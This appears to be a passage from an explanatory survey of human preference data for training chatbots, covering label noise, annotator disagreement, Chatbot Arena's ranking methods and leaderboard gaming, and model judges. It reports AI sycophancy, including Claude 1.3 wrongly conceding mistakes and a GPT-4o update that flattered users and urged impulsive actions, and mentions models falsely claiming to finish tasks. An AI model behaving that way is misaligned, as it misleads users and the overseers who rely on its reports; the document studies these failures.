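As with votes on images, random mistakes in comparisons cancel out over many labels if annotators choose the better answer more than half the time. Suppose they choose it 80% of the time, and somebody then reverses 30% of the labels at random. The better answer still wins 62% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so a reward model trained on these labels should still score it higher, though by a smaller margin.

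In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed some of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on them. Accuracy held up fairly well until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their original accuracy, and their predictions moved towards 50%, as the calculation suggests. These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because random guessing would keep 71% of the accuracy of a reward model that started at 70%. With that same starting accuracy, the worst result, for a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, would be an accuracy of about 55%.

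*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder test, which replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them, so about half of the replacements would be right by chance. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, and to 75.7% with half random. Shifting all the ratings systematically hardly changed accuracy.

Random error increases the number of labels a developer needs to find the better answer. For a close pair of answers, reversing a share e of the labels multiplies that number by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about six when e is 30%. In simulations for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random error changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Results still improved with model size in the same pattern, though less cleanly, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons would average out the noise.

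Wrong labels can also damage a reward model in ways that a developer who checks only accuracy would probably miss. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on Anthropic's comparisons with some labels reversed. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers halved once about 16% of labels were reversed, compared with about 33% for the larger model.

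The harm from wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models learned almost nothing useful, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Real mistakes are probably concentrated on close pairs, so tests that spread errors evenly may underestimate the harm. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels improved it, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. However, Stiennon's team did better by keeping uncertain labels, so low confidence alone is not a reason to discard a label.

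### Giving reliable annotators more weight

When several people label each pair, a developer can estimate whose votes deserve more weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combine the Dawid-Skene model with direct preference optimisation and similar training methods. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), has four steps:

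1. Estimate the true label of each pair (A, B or a tie) together with each annotator's error rates.
2. Give each annotator a reliability score, which is their estimated accuracy averaged over the three labels.
3. Remove the pairs whose most probable label is a tie.
4. Measure how far the remaining votes agree, counting reliable annotators more, and give divided pairs less weight in training.

If five equally reliable annotators label each pair, a pair with a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Ordinary training would give both pairs the same weight.

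The researchers tested RGPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. With Llama 3 8B and direct preference optimisation, RGPO raised the score on Arena-Hard, an automatically graded test with difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence produced about half that gain, raising the score to 45.2%. With another model, Qwen2.5 7B, RGPO lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1% but improved results on a second test.

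Much of the gain may come from removing divided pairs. RGPO classified 29.0% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12.3% when every vote counted equally. Without the weighting in step 4, Llama still scored 45.4%.

The results on HelpSteer2 support the same conclusion. Its data don't identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each of the six positions in the list of ratings as one annotator. About 1,000 people worked on the dataset, so each position presumably combines ratings from many people. RGPO still helped in most tests, but it can hardly have done so by identifying reliable individuals.

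RGPO also assumes that each pair has one true preference. In a pool that mostly likes detailed answers, someone who consistently prefers short ones will get a low reliability score. The method usefully corrects for disagreement caused by random error, but it removes the minority's views when the disagreement comes from taste.

### Real differences between people

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at what annotators disagreed about in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The HelpSteer2 figure includes the contested pairs that NVIDIA had removed from the published dataset.

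The researchers then read a sample of divided pairs and assigned causes to each, often more than one. These were the most common causes across the two datasets:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

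In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Two attentive people could easily choose differently, and a third vote would not show that either person was mistaken.

Reward models mostly fail to reflect disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which use a five-point scale. Where annotators agreed, it scored the preferred answer 1.57 points higher on average. Where annotators had strongly preferred opposite answers, it still scored one answer 1.34 points higher. Training a chatbot with this reward model would push it towards one side's preference almost as strongly as if everyone had agreed. The researchers also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and these were better at identifying the pairs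 that divided annotators.

This is good evidence that many disagreements have a reasonable explanation, but weaker evidence that the annotators had lasting tastes, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers. Someone who chose the short answer about necklaces might have chosen the long one the next day.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an attempt to record who holds which preferences. Its researchers recruited 1,500 people from many countries, including samples that matched the UK and US censuses. Participants filled in a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from chatbots, then rated answers in conversations, many of them about values and controversial subjects. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, and linked each rating to the participant's profile. However, each conversation belonged to one participant, so the data can't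 show how two people would judge the same answer.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful the same 150 chatbot requests were, from 0 (harmless) to 100. Most of the requests were borderline. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. But the traits the researchers measured, which also included moral values and empathy, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits.

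Some of the remaining variation comes from the requests, which no personal trait could explain. Even so, these figures suggest that a demographically balanced pool captures only a small part of the disagreement. People may still have stable views that a survey of their background and values doesn't predict. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted an individual's ratings better when adapted to that person.

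### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

Developers often pay more for experts, hoping for better labels. MultiPref can be used to test how much the choice of annotator pool matters, and Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that its two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. This figure includes items where one expert chose a response and the other called a tie. By the same measure, two people choosing at random among the three labels would disagree about 67% of the time.

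With only two people per pool, half of the expert majorities would depend on a rule for breaking ties. The two pools chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of the pairs, depending on the rule. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 similar items.

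Random error alone could produce a figure as high as 9.2%, so it doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. If all four people shared the same standard, never called a tie and independently chose the better answer 80% of the time, the two pools would still choose opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where both were unanimous. The 9.2% does show that agreement between two people is a poor guarantee that a label is right.

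Even so, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. A ranking averages thousands of comparisons, so disagreements that raise a model's win rate are partly offset by others that lower it. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Most of the models were further apart than that, and one gap was 11.1 points.

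A longer ranking has less room between models. From the size of these changes, Jha estimates that the difference between two models' win rates typically moves by about 2.6 points (one standard deviation) when the pool changes. Two models 0.8 points apart, as one pair in MultiPref was, would therefore have a 38% chance of swapping places. If more models share the same overall range, the gaps shrink and there are more neighbours to swap:

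| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

These figures assume evenly spaced models, which is why the chance for six is lower than the 38% for the closest pair in MultiPref. They are also based on changes in win rate for only six models. The general conclusion seems safe, but a swap between two models one point apart is a small change. A developer choosing between a clearly strong model and a clearly weak one would reach the same decision with either pool. Training a reward model gives more reason to worry, because the reward model learns from individual labels.

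### Answers without a preference behind them

People also answer questions they have no view on. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens in preference labelling too. If so, collecting more votes or modelling each person's taste won't help, because there is no stable preference to measure.

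The researchers accept that people often have a real preference when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who picks A in 75% of settings has a weak preference worth learning from. They worry about requests where annotators must judge harm, neutrality or other abstract qualities, and about dull requests where annotators have no reason to care.

They searched PRISM for cases in which a participant had rated the same answer to the same prompt twice, and found 44 in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They sorted these into four categories:

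| Category | Cases | Example of one person's scores | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no preference) | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference (formed on the spot) | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with care |
| Measurement artifact (a fault in the process) | 4 | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
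| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | Use for training and allow for different views |

The categories partly depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. For example, they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or thank-you as a non-attitude, though carelessness would explain many of these ratings equally well. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass a check without reading every greeting carefully. The 44 cases were also chosen for being inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are.

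Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests that a labelling project could build in:

- Time: does the annotator give the same answer to the same item later?
- Wording: does the answer survive a change of phrasing that leaves the meaning alone?
- Order: does the same response win when the two swap places on the screen?
- Related items: does the annotator take a coherent position across items about the same value?

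None of these tests would detect someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". That is a problem of validity, and finding it requires interviews or comparing how different groups answer the same question.

The researchers applied the wording test to PluriHarms, using three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. A person's two ratings differed by at most 15 points 70.8% of the time and by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Another pair was less clearly equivalent, with one question about degrees common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs and another about where its chief executive had studied. Someone who cares about privacy could reasonably rate the question about a single person as more harmful.

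### How much filtering changes the labels

*Position* claims that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms requests, but its appendix gives a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five people at random and called a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the result for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, so 11.3% is probably the better estimate of the effect of filtering. Removing half the annotators at random would also change some labels, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests.

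The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It uses a person's ratings of different requests on one theme, such as self-harm, rather than repeated answers to the same request. It divides the variance of those ratings by the variance expected for a random selection of that person's ratings. A person who rates everything about self-harm as dangerous therefore counts as more consistent than one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for methods.

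This could help explain why the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues think the difference suggests that unstable judgements are biased towards leniency. But people who consider each request individually may find more of them harmless. If so, filtering would remove some of the most careful annotators. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering improves a reward model.

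### Asking the same person twice

In the small *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study described earlier, people repeated 68% of 75 choices after three days. The 95% interval is roughly 57% to 77%, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person making several comparisons.

That is no higher than the 72% agreement between different annotators in Stiennon's summarisation project. If people agree with themselves no more often than they agree with others, differences in taste can't explain much of the disagreement. But the tasks were too different for a firm conclusion, because participants in the small study rated answers to their own questions and could call a tie.

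Ghafouri and colleagues ran a larger but less exact test on PRISM, where they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them (19.9%). The researchers emphasise that the median annotator was inconsistent in 56.4% of such cases. Both figures can be true if a few people with many consistent ratings account for a large share of the cases.

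Wu used a method from psychology to test how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty people on Prolific compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices on a separate page. In 200 trials, this page presented the rejected answer as their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One person had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

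The result shows that a plausible written explanation is weak evidence that a recorded choice is correct. The 91% figure isn't an estimate of how many preference labels are arbitrary, because ordinary platforms don't secretly swap answers. The participants also couldn't see the two answers side by side, so they may have forgotten which one they had picked, and some of their explanations described the original choice.

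Repeating some items is cheap, because at 50 cents per label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels costs $250. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Twenty repeats are too few to compare individuals, because someone who truly gives the same answer 68% of the time could easily score anywhere from 48% to 88%. Combined over a whole project, the repeats would give a useful estimate of how much disagreement comes from annotators changing their own answers.

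### Biases that more votes can't remove

Annotators can also agree for a bad reason, such as a shared taste for longer answers. If that taste leaves each person with a 45% chance of choosing the better of two answers, a majority of 101 people will choose correctly only about 16% of the time, and adding more people makes the majority even less likely to be right.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains why independent judgements don't protect against a shared bias. If working conditions push annotators' choices in one direction, averaging doesn't remove the effect, even when annotators don't influence each other. If their errors are also correlated, extra annotators add less information. With a correlation of 0.1, for example, 100 annotators provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The paper's hypothesis that stress changes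 which answers annotators prefer is untested.

Annotators as a group tend to share a bias towards longer answers, although individuals often disagree about how much detail they want, as the divided pairs in MultiPref show. The bias isn't entirely a mistake, since longer answers may also be more useful, but a reward model can rely on length when it has little else to learn from. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half the labels reversed. Random error can therefore strengthen a systematic bias, even though it looks harmless in tests of accuracy.

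Confident writing also biases preference labels. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness and complexity of generated answers, and asked people to mark errors and judge overall quality. People preferred the more assertive answers, and their overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. Asking about errors separately didn't remove this bias, because tone also affected which errors people marked. The study also found preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes chatbots more assertive, which would make their mistakes harder to notice in the next round of labelling.

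### Flattery and its later correction

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five chatbots. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. To see whether annotators had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from these features.

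The model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. When the researchers used the reward model for Claude 2 to select answers or train a model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

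Human preferences therefore seemed to be one cause of sycophancy, but the analysis didn't separate deserved agreement from flattery. A good answer should agree with a user who says that Paris is the capital of France. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by using a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, and Community Alignment collects comparisons from people in five countries.

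| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the apparent preference for agreement in Anthropic's data was therefore appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple claim that annotators teach models to flatter. That conclusion is fair for Community Alignment, but Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement even more strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. The datasets differ in their users, answers and instructions, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the different results.

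A chatbot can also become more sycophantic after training. In one experiment, placing a description of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Better preference labels might reduce the sycophancy models start with, but developers would still have to test the models with the personal information they receive in use.

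## Votes and ratings from ordinary users, 2023 to 2026

Many chatbot users will judge answers to their own questions for free, whereas paid annotators usually judge what a requester gives them. Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, uses users' votes to rank models. A company called Arena now runs the site. Chatbot developers also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks inside their own products, and OpenAI has used them in training.

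### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. They can continue the conversation before they vote for one model, call a tie or click "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The operators choose which models to pair, and filter out conversations that mention a model or its developer.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena ranks models from users' votes. Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes together and gives each score a confidence interval. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own, so models with similar scores can share a rank. On Arena's chess-style scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote between them.

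Small leads take many votes to confirm. Suppose model A wins 52% of its votes against model B, ignoring ties, which is a lead of about 14 points. The 95% interval must extend less than 2 percentage points either way to exclude 50%:

n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.02)² = 2,401 votes

Even then, if A's true win rate is 52%, about half of all samples this size will fall short of 52% by chance and fail to confirm A's lead. It takes about 4,900 votes to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Votes from comparisons with other models also help, because the scores are calculated from all the results together.

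### The case for open voting

Chiang and colleagues argue that fixed test questions become less useful over time because models may have seen them in training, and that many real requests have no single correct answer. Arena's users supply new prompts every day. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. A program sorted their prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which contained only 1% of the prompts.

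To check the votes, graduate students at Berkeley acted as experts and relabelled a random sample of Arena comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up facts. The experts agreed with users 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

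These agreement percentages overstate how informative the votes are, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. People who voted for it just as often without reading the answers would agree 67% to 75% of the time. If the reported win rates leave out ties, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between −0.07 and 0.42 for users and experts. It was only somewhat higher between experts, at 0.16 for one pair of models and 0.51 for the other. Overall, users favoured the same model as the experts, but by a smaller margin. The check therefore supports using votes to rank models that clearly differ in quality, but it is weak evidence that votes can rank models that are close.

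### Style and the Llama 4 episode

Users also reward presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(sA − sB + γ × z)

Here z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and γ is the effect of length, estimated from the votes. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. The scores s estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and format. Because z is relative to the combined length, an extra 20 tokens (word fragments) count for much more when the answers are short. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is 0.02, but for answers of 40 and 20 it is 0.33.

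With this correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered far more than formatting. However, a longer answer may win because it shows useful working, and the correction then removes credit the model deserves. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials to separate the effect of length itself from that of useful working. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone, but developers can still gain from any habit of their models that it does not measure.

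In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Meta had customised this version to appeal to voters, and it was not the one people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. When Arena tested the downloadable version, several older models scored higher. The score of 1417 may well have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but it did not show how much they would like the model Meta released.

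Surge AI, a labelling company, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer made up a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz*. The company has an interest in this result because it sells the careful labelling that Arena does without. If there were no ties, 52% would mean that users did slightly worse than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier check by experts.

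### Private testing and unequal access to data

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased models on Arena and published only the score of the one they released. The team counted 27 private variants from Meta before the Llama 4 launch and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

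Choosing the best of many scores raises the published score partly through luck. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 scores for identical models would be about 14 points too high on average. In its reply, Arena estimated the effect at 11 points and said it disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena correctly objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

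The researchers also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still benefit from it.

Real differences between variants probably matter more. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. Arena considers testing variants privately a legitimate use of the site, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But if voters like long answers full of emoji, private testing also helps developers find the variant that best suits that taste. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address this incentive to game the ranking.

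Arena denies favouring any developer. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, any developer can submit variants if there is capacity, and it tested nine variants for Cohere. It promised to state the rule explicitly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived after release. New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but the developer still chooses which variant to release. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score and limit how many a developer can test, for example to three at a time.

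Testing also gives developers data. Those that serve a model through their own systems see every prompt users send it, while others can request only 20% of the data from their models' battles. Google's and OpenAI's models had each taken part in enough battles to receive about a fifth of all the data. To see what such data are worth, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data:

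| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rates are against Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Arena replies that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and no human votes, so the result doesn't show a gain on Arena itself. But the questions come from Arena users, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. The experiment makes some advantage on Arena likely but doesn't measure its size.

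Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Bradley-Terry scores assume that conditions stay the same, but the share of Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a score based mostly on English prompts. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

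### Dishonest votes

Hiding models' names makes it harder for users to vote for a favourite, but they may recognise a model by its style. A few dishonest votes can matter when scores are close. If a new model wins half of 2,900 honest votes and all of 100 dishonest ones, its win rate rises from 50% to 51.7%, which adds about 12 points to its rating on the Elo scale.

Chiang and colleagues tried to detect suspicious users with a statistical test that compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They ran it on 25 normal users and 25 suspicious ones, who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times. The stricter version of the test flagged 14 users, including 13 of the 25 suspicious ones. Suspicious users who behaved normally some of the time were harder to catch, and a careful manipulator would presumably also mix in normal behaviour.

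### Recruiting a known sample of people

Arena's designers expected its voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking based on the judgements of 23,404 paid participants from the US and UK. The researchers work for Prolific, the site that supplied the participants. They recruited people by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data. Participants chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each to the same two anonymous models. They then picked a winner overall and on four qualities.

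Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Age affected the ranking most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

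Some of these shifts must be due to chance. Each demographic group made about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons, so an average model appeared only 130 to 190 times per group, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably. But the same noise affects the ethnic and political groups, so the larger effect of age is probably real. Arena can't detect or correct such differences without knowing who its voters are.

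Asking about separate qualities was less successful. Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing the overall winner. Most people asked for information about subjects such as health, sport or cooking, which seldom leads to unsafe answers, even from an unsafe model. The researchers recommend testing safety with special scenarios. Paying participants can also make their questions less realistic, because some may ask questions whose answers they don't need.

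Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another rival ranking, which also corrects for style. Other arenas cover specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) has people compare complete data-analysis reports and explain their votes, which can show a developer what to improve.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in training

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it depends on what the user expects. A "both are bad" vote on Arena also depends on expectations, and these votes suggest that expectations rise over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes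 were cast.

The change also appeared among individual voters, identified by internet address, so new users can't explain all of it. The researchers couldn't rule out harder prompts as a partial explanation, because the data contained only labels for the prompts and not their text, but the increase persisted among easy English prompts. Thumbs-up rates from different years may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift by using votes from the same month on other unchanged models as a reference.

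Training on thumbs data may also make a model more sycophantic. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

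ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.86 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

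OpenAI didn't publish the weights or measure how much the thumbs data contributed. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresh data. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. The results were good, which is to be expected if users like flattery, since OpenAI had used some of the same feedback to train the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It has since promised to add one, and to block releases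 over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. It still considers thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Where the rankings stand in late 2026

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October and that Arena claims tens of millions of visitors a month. Arena sells detailed analyses of user feedback to AI developers whose models it ranks, so it has a financial interest in keeping them as customers. This doesn't show that payments affect the scores, but it makes equal treatment in testing more important.

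The leading models are extremely close. These scores come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), which covers Arena's overall text ranking in the first week of September. The last column shows how often the leader should win against each model, ignoring ties:

| Rank | Model | Score | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1505 | 50.3% |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1494 | 51.9% |
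| 12 | Kimi K3 Max | 1489 | 52.6% |
| 20 | GLM 5.3 Max | 1482 | 53.6% |

The intervals for the top two models were ±5 and ±4 points, so the scores don't establish which is better. Even a confirmed lead over the twentieth model would be a poor reason to choose the first if the twentieth were much cheaper. The scores don't show that the models are equally capable at difficult work, because many everyday questions are probably too easy to reveal differences between them. In HUMAINE, which tested older models, GPT-4.1 judged that 92.6% of conversations had achieved their purpose.

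In addition to collecting preference votes, Arena introduced an Alignment Index in October 2026. It measures whether models take actions that users didn't request, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. A user who votes for the more pleasing answer could easily miss all three faults, especially the false claim. In the preliminary results, OpenAI's models took several of the top places, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

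## Language models as judges alongside human annotators, 2023 to 2026

A model judge is a language model that compares or grades outputs in place of a person, or beside one. It can quickly compare two versions of a chatbot. Votes on Arena are free, but a developer can't order 5,000 of them overnight for such a comparison. In 2026, Jha had three open models judge 2,500 comparisons each, with the answers in both orders, which took between 49 and 122 minutes per model on a single workstation. In 2023, Arena's founders produced the result that made model judges common.

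### GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

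When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people. The 85% figure covers only about 64% of the comparisons, because in the rest either GPT-4 or the person called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed.

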